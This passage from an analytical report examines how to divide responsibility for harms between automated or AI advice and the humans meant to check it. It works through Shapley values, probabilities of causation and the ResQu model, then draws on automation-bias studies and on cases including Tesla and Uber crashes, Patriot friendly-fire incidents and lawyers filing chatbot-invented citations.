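The but-for test can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a pharmacist skipped a check on a day when the software was ignoring all rejections. Neither the check nor working software would have saved the patient on its own, so neither failure counts as a cause under the test. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier measure that avoids this result. It sets responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. Here only the software would have to change, so N is 1 and the pharmacist's responsibility for skipping the check is one-half.

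In the ordinary case, where the software works, N is 0 for both the wrong advice and the missed check. Each scores 1, so the total is again more than 100 per cent. Douer and Meyer consider the measure unsuitable for dividing responsibility between people and intelligent systems, partly because the two usually perform interdependent functions.

### The Shapley split

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces shares that do add up to the total harm. It introduces the factors one at a time, assigns each the harm it adds, and averages the results over every possible order. In the hospital example, it starts from correct advice and diligent review, with no harms.

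1. **Wrong advice comes first.** Diligent pharmacists miss 5 of the 50 errors, so wrong advice adds 5 harms. Hurried review then raises the total to 25, adding 20.
2. **Hurried review comes first.** It adds nothing, because there are no errors to miss. Wrong advice then adds all 25 harms.

The model's share is the average of 5 and 25, which is 15. The share of hurried review is the average of 20 and 0, which is 10. The model therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the 25 harms, and hurried review for 40 per cent.

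Much of this split is convention rather than measurement. Twenty of the harms occurred only because the advice was wrong and the review was hurried, and the method attributes ten to each cause. Nothing in the hospital's records supports dividing them equally rather than in some other proportion.

The result also depends on how many errors diligent pharmacists are assumed to miss. If they would have missed 30 per cent instead of 10, wrong advice alone would have caused 15 harms, and the split would be 20 harms to the model and 5 to hurried review.

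A Shapley split also depends on how many factors the investigator lists. Suppose review is hurried only when a manager sets a tight target and the pharmacists comply with it. The 20 shared harms are then divided among three factors instead of two. The model's share falls from 15 to 11.7, and the target and the pharmacists' compliance get 6.7 each. The tool's vendor would therefore benefit from splitting the hospital's side into as many factors as possible. An investigator who reports a Shapley split should also report the harms under each combination of factors, so that readers can see how the split was calculated.

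Qi and colleagues object instead that Shapley values tend to assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They propose comparing each bad outcome with what people would have decided without the AI. An outcome is "inevitable" if people alone would have made the same mistake, and "avoidable" if they would not.

They designed this scheme for systems that decide alone when confident and refer the remaining cases to a person. Responsibility for avoidable outcomes goes to the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism. For inevitable outcomes, it goes to the person if the system referred the case, and otherwise to the AI and the designer. They acknowledge that this last rule may seem odd, since a referral would not have changed the result, but justify it by the standard a responsible AI system should meet.

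The scheme seems to assume that a person who receives a referred case decides as well as someone working alone. In the hospital, every case goes to a pharmacist, and the wrong advice makes the pharmacists' decisions worse. The scheme has no obvious category for mistakes people make because of the advice. However, its comparison with unaided people is the right way to find out how often the advice changed the outcome.

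### The probability that the advice changed the outcome

How many of the 25 harmed patients would have been safe if the pharmacist had received no advice? The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the "probability of necessity" for such questions. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain condition, given that both occurred.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions it equals:

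(risk with the condition − risk without it) / risk with the condition

In the hospital, the risk of a wrong decision is 0.50 with wrong advice and 0.24 with no advice:

(0.50 − 0.24) / 0.50 = 0.52

The advice therefore changed the outcome in 52 per cent of the harms, or 13 out of 25. This share equals (R − 1) / R, the formula used earlier for the share of drivers' long glances due to automation, with R here being 0.50 / 0.24, or about 2.1. Tian and Pearl note that American courts have often used a ratio above 2 as a test of legal responsibility, because it puts the probability of causation above one-half.

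To avoid confounding, the cases with and without advice must be comparable, and the pharmacists in the two groups must be equally skilled and equally hurried. If the hospital gave the tool's users the difficult patients and the unaided pharmacists the easy ones, the 24 per cent would be too low. If unaided pharmacists would have been wrong in 40 per cent of the difficult cases, the probability falls to (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 20 per cent.

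**Monotonicity** requires that wrong advice never prevent a mistake the person would have made alone. This condition can fail when, for example, a pharmacist who would have overlooked a patient's kidney disease sees a wrong recommendation that looks odd, opens the file to find out why, and notices the disease.

Without monotonicity, 52 per cent is only a lower bound. With wrong advice, 25 of the 50 cases end in harm, and without advice 12 would, but the hospital does not know how far the two groups overlap. If all 12 patients are among the 25, the advice made the difference for the other 13. If none of them are, the advice harmed 25 patients who would otherwise have been safe and protected 12 who would otherwise have been harmed, so it made the difference in every harm that occurred. The true figure is between 52 and 100 per cent, and a larger sample of the same kind would not narrow this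 range.

More detail about the cases can narrow it. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter bounds from additional measurements, such as patients' characteristics. Suppose half of the 50 patients have kidney disease:

| Patients | Harms with wrong advice | Harms with no advice | Fewest harms due to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 without kidney disease | 20 | 2 | 18 |
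| 25 with kidney disease | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| All 50 | 25 | 12 | 18 |

The lower bound rises from 13 harms to 18, or 72 per cent. The table also shows that monotonicity fails, because patients with kidney disease did better when the pharmacist received wrong advice than when there was none. (With groups this small, an investigator would have to check that the difference was not due to chance.)

Similar limits apply to AI tools that give an expert a short list of possible answers. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) distinguishes two versions of an assumption called monotonicity. The stronger version concerns what an expert would have done in each individual case. It can't be tested directly because nobody can observe the same decision both with and without a change to the list. The weaker version compares success rates, so an experiment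 can test it, but it yields only bounds on the average harm.

The 52 per cent describes the 25 harms as a group. It does not mean that the advice was 52 per cent responsible for each one. For a particular patient, the investigator needs evidence about that decision, such as a note the pharmacist wrote before seeing the recommendation.

The number of harms attributed to the model can also depend on whether its advice is compared with correct advice or with no advice. Correct advice would have prevented all 25 harms, while giving no advice would have prevented at least 13. A report that attributes harm to "the model" should state which comparison it uses.

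### Measuring the person's contribution

Douer and Meyer approach the problem from the person's side. Their model, called ResQu, measures how much of the variation in final decisions is not explained by the automated system. In a simple system where the person has the last word, the formula is:

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision, Y is the system's recommendation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no decision has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one answer is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once the recommendation is known. The person's responsibility is 0 if they always follow the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if their decisions are unrelated to its recommendations.

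Suppose the hospital's tool recommends the drug for half of the patients and makes its errors evenly in both directions. The hurried pharmacists reverse 25 recommendations in 1,000. The remaining uncertainty is:

−0.025 × log₂(0.025) − 0.975 × log₂(0.975) ≈ 0.17 bits

H(Z) is 1 bit, so the pharmacists' responsibility is about 17 per cent. The same calculation gives other kinds of reviewer these scores:

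| Reviewer | Recommendations reversed | Harms | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without looking | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Hurried | 25 | 25 | 17% |
| Diligent | 45 | 5 | 26% |
| Catches every error | 50 | 0 | 29% |
| Decides by tossing a coin | about 500 | about 500 | 100% |

ResQu measures influence over decisions, whether good or bad, so it is unsuitable for assigning blame. The pharmacist who never looks has the lowest score, but even a perfect one scores below 30 per cent because the tool is usually right.

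This measure of responsibility is more useful for judging whether an organisation has given its reviewers a real role. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simplified weapon system in which an operator authorises each attack, and found that the operator's responsibility fell below 20 per cent when the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They concluded that requiring a "human in the loop" does not ensure that the human has much influence. The person may instead become a "moral crumple zone", carrying the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails.

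These results assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the automation is and has independent information about each target. The model also assumes that the system and the person do not change over time, so it fits poorly if reviewers are still learning or getting tired. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) offers some support from a laboratory test, which found that the model could help predict how people behaved and how responsible they felt, taking some systematic biases into account.

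ResQu does not work for a single incident because it uses entropy, which describes a distribution of decisions, and an incident provides only one decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person rather than the system. The other measures how reasonable the person's action was, given the information they had.

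In Douer and Meyer's worked example, an alarm reports a signal in a setting where only 20 per cent of events are signals. Based on the alarm alone, the probability of a real signal is 72 per cent. Based on the person's own observation alone, it is 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent, so the person ignores the alarm, but the alarm turns out to be correct. By their measures, the person contributed 79 per cent of the information, and the decision was fully reasonable. A sensible policy will lead to this kind of mistake in 8 per cent of such cases.

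A person with no observation of their own should act on the same alarm, even though such alarms are wrong 28 per cent of the time, because missing a signal is the worst mistake in the example.

One weakness of the reasonableness measure for investigators is that it takes the person's information as given. A pharmacist who never opened the patient's file could score as fully reasonable because the file was not part of what she knew, but whether she should have opened it is often the main issue.

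The score also depends on the units of the payoffs, because the formula uses exponentials. In one of the paper's examples, the less attractive of two nearly equal options scores 78 per cent. With the same payoffs in units a hundred times smaller, such as pence instead of pounds, that option would score almost zero.

### How often people miss wrong advice

All these calculations need a miss rate, but investigators rarely have one for the workplace they are investigating. Experiments with clinicians give some idea of the possible range.

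*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an often-cited experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on a standard scale for breast images. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

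| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If a hospital blamed one of them for missing such an error, it would have to explain why it expected that radiologist to catch it.

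The radiologists were also wrong about 18 to 20 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. Removing the model's errors would have prevented every harm in the hospital example, but it will not always do so. If the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult, correct suggestions would have prevented about two-thirds of the mistakes that very experienced readers made after wrong suggestions, and about three-quarters of those that inexperienced readers made. A randomised study cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

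The mammography figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they do not provide an equivalent of the hospital's 24 per cent. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals is closer to what an investigator needs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that incorrect AI recommendations lowered participants' accuracy significantly below their baseline. Wrong advice can therefore cause mistakes as well as fail to prevent them.

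*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial compared AI-trained physicians who saw erroneous recommendations with others who saw error-free ones, and each physician could choose whether to use the model. This design can estimate how many mistakes a better model would prevent, but not how the physicians would have done without a model.

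A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, held the wrong advice constant and varied how the software presented it. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models.

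The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so it cannot be converted into a miss rate, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. But the model's recommendations were the same in both groups, and random assignment makes it unlikely that better physicians explain the difference. Some of the control group's mistakes therefore came from how the software presented the advice, a cause that investigators cannot record if their only categories are the model and the physician.

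Miss rates measured in experiments do not transfer directly to a hospital or an office. The suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the later mammograms and half of the 2026 trial's cases. An organisation would probably stop using a tool that failed so often. People who encounter frequent errors may become suspicious and check more, so miss rates in practice could be higher. But participants in these experiments may have been less careful because none of them was treating a real patient.

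### Rare errors

The more reliable a system is, the less practice its checkers get at finding errors. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

In its report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB cites an experiment in which viewers missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious road hazards when only 1 per cent of scenes contained one. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) reports the experiment, and *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) describes the method. Thirty-two drivers watched real dashboard-camera clips, each lasting a third of a second, and decided whether the scene required immediate action to avoid a collision. Hazards appeared in 10 per cent of the clips in one session and 1 per cent in the other.

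The researchers told half of the participants about the low-prevalence effect beforehand, but the warning did not reduce it. A memo reminding staff to stay alert for rare AI errors may therefore do little. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* also suggests that people have little voluntary control over the effect. Radiologists miss perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of breast cancers in screening, and the article suggests that rarity may account for about half of those misses.

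Song and Wolfe combined results from five experiments with ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. Viewers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4 per cent of clips as when they appeared in half. This effect was weaker in some versions of the experiment, and it was not statistically significant in the version with hazards in only 1 per cent of clips.

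The 57 per cent is a rough figure because each participant saw only about six hazards among the 580 clips in the 1 per cent session, or fewer than 200 across all participants. Most reviewers also have far more than a third of a second to look. An investigator should not assume that a clerk reading a report will miss 57 per cent of its errors.

The finding still matters for judging a checker. Suppose the vendor improves the hospital's tool so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and the pharmacists' miss rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent because errors have become rare. Harms fall from 25 to 8, so patients are safer, but someone who sees only the miss rate might conclude that the pharmacists had become careless.

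The miss rate used for comparison needs the same care. If the hospital tested its diligent pharmacists in an exercise where half of the recommendations were wrong, their 10 per cent miss rate probably underestimates how often they would miss errors in everyday work.

The San Antonio crash shows that the rarity of a hazard does not excuse every failure to notice it. The NTSB considered the Ford driver's last glance at the road too short for him to detect the hazard and begin to avoid it. The laboratory result helps to explain why such a short glance was unlikely to prevent the crash. It does not explain why he looked so briefly when he had a clear view of the car ahead and, unlike the viewers in the experiment, could have chosen to watch for longer.

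### Where the division breaks down

Sometimes the categories of "model error" and "failed oversight" do not fit the facts well enough for any of these calculations to help.

The NTSB found that both Ford crashes were probably outside the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems. If so, the failure to brake was a model error in the broad sense, but the equipment may have worked as its designers intended. To calculate what "removing the error" would have prevented, an investigator has to choose an alternative, such as a car with better sensors, a lower maximum speed for hands-free driving, or no hands-free driving at night. Each alternative would prevent a different set of crashes and involves a decision by the manufacturer or a regulator.

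What counts as an error can also change with the rules. The NTSB notes that a recently issued federal safety standard covers scenarios like these two crashes. A failure to brake that was a design limit in a 2022 car could violate the standard in a later car.

Suppose the hospital's tool displays only a risk score, with no reasons, and the pharmacists have no other information about the patient. Diligent pharmacists would miss as many errors as hurried ones. The Shapley split would then assign all 25 harms to the model, but blaming the model alone would be misleading because the hospital had set up a review that could not work.

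Partly readable outputs are more common and harder to judge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An investigator should therefore have someone try to verify the output from the same screen rather than assume that a displayed explanation made the check possible.

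Some checks leave too little time for any person to act. According to its records, the car in the Philadelphia crash detected the stationary Hyundai as the vehicle ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was less than 50 feet away. In the simulator study cited by the NTSB, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, even after short glances away. No driver could have used an alert given 0.4 seconds before impact. The Philadelphia driver could have seen the stopped cars earlier by watching the road, so her monitoring remains relevant. Many office systems offer no such independent view. If an AI agent completes a payment half a second after displaying it, even a diligent reviewer will miss every error, and the investigator should find out who decided to count that display as a safeguard.

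## What accident boards, courts and public inquiries have found

Investigators have published few full investigations of over-reliance. The most thorough are of car crashes, where the NTSB has examined the driver, the manufacturer and the regulator. Courts and public inquiries have dealt with comparable failures in law firms and at the British Post Office, but they answer different questions from accident boards, so their findings are not equivalent to a finding of probable cause.

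### Williston: a driver with his hands off the wheel

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida. An oncoming Tesla Model S drove under the lorry's trailer at 74 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's failure to react because of "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The board found that Autopilot's design contributed to the over-reliance by letting the Tesla driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against.

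The evidence came largely from the car's record of when the driver's hands were on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1 per cent. He also used Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, although Tesla advised drivers to use it only on limited-access roads. Both drivers could see far enough to have prevented the crash.

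The NTSB found that a steering-wheel sensor is a poor way to measure a driver's attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, or watch the road with both hands in his lap. The 25 seconds show that the driver in this case ignored an instruction, but his failure to brake or steer is better evidence that he was not looking.

The NTSB's findings do not fully support its statement of probable cause, which attributes the driver's inattention to over-reliance. The board found that his pattern of use indicated over-reliance and a poor understanding of the system's limits, but it also found that investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. Kahn and colleagues write that investigations found he had been watching a film, which is not among the NTSB's findings.

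Nothing in the car had broken. Neither Autopilot nor the emergency braking recognised the crossing traffic, because Tesla had not designed them to. NHTSA tested the car and found no defect, and none of the manufacturers it contacted had designed emergency braking for such collisions in models up to 2016. The NTSB, however, objected that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough, even though the system could identify the type of road it was on.

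Board member Christopher Hart added in a concurring statement that very few owners read the manual. He also criticised the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying, but members of the public may conclude that they can stop paying attention.

### Mountain View: the regulator enters the findings

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to suitable conditions and to monitor drivers more effectively. By 2020, it had rated Tesla's response to both requests unacceptable.

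On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit. It gave no alert and accelerated towards the speed the driver had set. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

At Mountain View the automation created the hazard, whereas at Williston it had missed one created by another driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the Mountain View crash first to Autopilot steering the car out of its lane "due to system limitations", and then to the driver's lack of response, caused by distraction, likely from a phone game, and over-reliance on Autopilot. The car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed by making it easier for him to become complacent and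 inattentive.

None of the 23 numbered findings mentions over-reliance by this driver. The finding about his failure to respond gives distraction by the game as the most likely reason. The NTSB's report on the Ford BlueCruise crashes has a similar mismatch between its findings and its probable cause, so anyone who cites these cases as evidence that over-reliance causes crashes should read both.

The NTSB also found that the crash cushion in front of the barrier was still damaged from a collision 11 days earlier, because the highway patrol had not reported the damage and the state was slow to make repairs. It concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. He was using a phone supplied by his employer, Apple, which had no policy against using phones while driving.

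The NTSB criticized NHTSA most strongly. It called the regulator's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because the agency relied on waiting for problems to occur. It also found that NHTSA's defects office had failed to investigate thoroughly how drivers were misusing Autopilot, or whether the driver monitoring worked. These criticisms are in the findings but not in the probable cause, which names no federal agency.

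In March 2019, a Tesla drove under a lorry's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in a third fatal crash that closely resembled the first. The NTSB again attributed the crash to both the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's over-reliance on automation, and listed the system's operational design as a contributing factor.

NHTSA eventually came to a similar view. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add controls and alerts. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation that covered the recall's software update.

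### Tempe: a professional operator

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had a paid operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the car's last seconds:

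- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the system detected Herzberg. It classed her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and discarded her previous positions at each change, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing.
- **1.2 seconds before impact**, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
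- **0.2 seconds before impact**, the delay ended. Braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften one.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, suggested this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

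Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video throughout. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction just before the crash.

The NTSB used a hypothetical attentive driver for comparison. The car was coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane, so such a driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the driver would then have had 1.9 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. This limit is slightly strict because it ignores the extra time a car gains as it slows down, and a calculation based on stopping distance puts it nearer 2.7 seconds. Both figures exceed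 the average response time of 1.5 seconds in the simulator study that the board later cited for the Ford crashes.

The NTSB therefore had good grounds to conclude that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It is less clear how many operators could have stayed attentive. In the same report, the board wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and it found that Uber had made the job harder:

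- About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road at times to record events on the tablet.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, which could have revealed phone use.
- Uber's test division had no safety department. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

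The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

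The board did not name over-reliance, but it described the operator's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is a claim about people in general, and the main evidence that she was complacent is the distraction itself. She was streaming the video for the whole trip, so the car's performance on that trip cannot explain why she started streaming, though its performance on previous shifts might.

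Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticizes the division between "probable cause" and "contributing factors", objecting that the NTSB accepted the evidence against Uber and then blamed Vasquez. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions. His description fits the report well, but the first sentence of the probable cause does not mention Uber.

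### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

The criminal case concerned only the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

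Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the conduct caused a death. The conviction therefore establishes that Vasquez was reckless, but not how much her conduct contributed to the death compared with the software or Uber's decisions. The NTSB made its recommendations to Uber, NHTSA, the state of Arizona and an association of vehicle licensing authorities because they could change how companies test such cars.

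*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. Elish uses the term for cases where people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, even if nobody intends this, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission identified systemic problems, but wrote that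 without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Whether Vasquez was in a moral crumple zone depends on how strictly one defines the term. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that she was, because she was one part of a larger system that failed. It applies the term whether or not the operator could have helped to avoid the failure, a definition that would cover almost anyone blamed for an accident in a complex system. Elish's definition is narrower because it requires that the operator had limited control. Vasquez could not change the software, but she could watch the road and brake, and the NTSB found that she was trained, knew the system and was neither tired nor impaired.

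*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue but not the most culpable, and that an operator's failure to intervene is the part of an accident observers see most easily. Blaming the operator is unfair if the conditions for holding a person responsible are missing. Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, seems to meet those conditions, so the stronger complaint is that she alone faced charges, although other people had removed the second operator and switched off the emergency braking.

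Another objection is that people do not reliably blame the human. In three studies, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that participants blamed machine drivers substantially, often as much as human drivers in similar roles. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes conflicting later results. One experiment found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers made errors, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation tested.

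These experiments weaken any claim that the public always blames the operator. They are less relevant to prosecutors, who need a defendant whose conduct fits an offence. Watching a video fits one more easily than a series of engineering decisions does. Investigators can best use the idea of a moral crumple zone as a warning to check who else had control, because it cannot show that a particular operator was blameless.

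### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry published its conclusions on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The contributing factors the board identified included classification criteria that were too broad for the threat in Iraq, the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training, and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

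The board also noted that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas the sky over Iraq contained thousands of friendly flights and few enemy missiles. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Both bodies described conditions that encourage automation bias, but neither named it as the cause.

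Later accounts put more emphasis on trust in the automation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued that the army had automated the system without working out what its operators still had to do or training them to do it. Kahn and colleagues also stress the army's training in their comparison of Patriot and AEGIS.

The official findings and the later accounts are compatible, but they support different claims about the soldiers. The Tornado's crew died because the soldiers acted on a wrong classification, so automation bias is a plausible description of the error. To show that the soldiers over-relied on the system, an investigator would also need evidence that they had contrary information and time to use it. They had about a minute, and the aircraft had not identified itself as friendly. There is a stronger case that the army as an organisation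 relied too much on the system, because it had trained its crews to do so.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility in military teams that include AI, describes some operators who understand the situation but feel like a cog in the machine, and others who lack that understanding because they had to decide too quickly, had learned to trust the system, or had the wrong information. Any of them may feel unfairly treated when society singles them out as negligent.

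### Lawyers and invented citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York after a serving cart hit his knee. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, one of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find supporting precedents, and the chatbot invented several. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing without reading any of the cases it cited. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

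In Mata v. Avianca, Judge Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but American lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a court document. Because Castel had raised the matter of sanctions himself, he also had to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He based that finding largely on the fact that Mata's lawyers continued to stand by the invented cases after Avianca's lawyers said they could not find them and the court demanded copies.

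Schwartz's conduct fits the six questions for a finding of over-reliance unusually well. The output was wrong, he acted on it, and contrary information arrived in time for him to withdraw it. He also told the court that he had not understood that ChatGPT could invent cases. The court treated this as an account of his state of mind, whereas a safety investigator would have looked into it further.

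Castel's decision gives some of the reasons the check failed. The firm's legal database gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, and LoDuca relied on a colleague he had known for more than 25 years. A safety investigator would want to know why the firm took a federal case without full access to federal decisions, and what it expected a signature to certify. Castel did not need to answer those questions, because a lawyer who signs without checking breaches the duty whatever the reason.

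Such rulings have since become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court documents. It passed 500 entries before the end of 2025, when he was reporting two or three new cases a day. At that rate, it would have passed 1,000 by summer 2026. Many entries concern people without a lawyer. The database includes only cases that somebody caught and a court discussed, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of AI-assisted documents contain invented material.

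Penalties have grown more severe for some lawyers. In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama found that fines were not deterring lawyers from filing citations invented by chatbots. She removed three lawyers from the case, including two who had not used the chatbot but had failed to check a colleague's citations. She did not penalise their firm.

Courts can also over-rely on automated outputs. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (June 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order that relied on nonexistent cases. The trial judge had signed the order without catching the problem, as LoDuca had done with his filing in New York.

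The High Court in London has moved a little closer to asking why verification fails. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), it warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings. It also told leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to prevent this, and said future hearings would examine whether they had. Courts will learn more about the causes by looking at supervision, but they will still be deciding whether someone breached a duty.

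### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that led to the wrongful prosecution of sub-postmasters. Horizon was not AI, but the case is relevant because the Post Office, and courts applying a rule of evidence, relied on its output for years, and no single operator's lapse can explain what happened.

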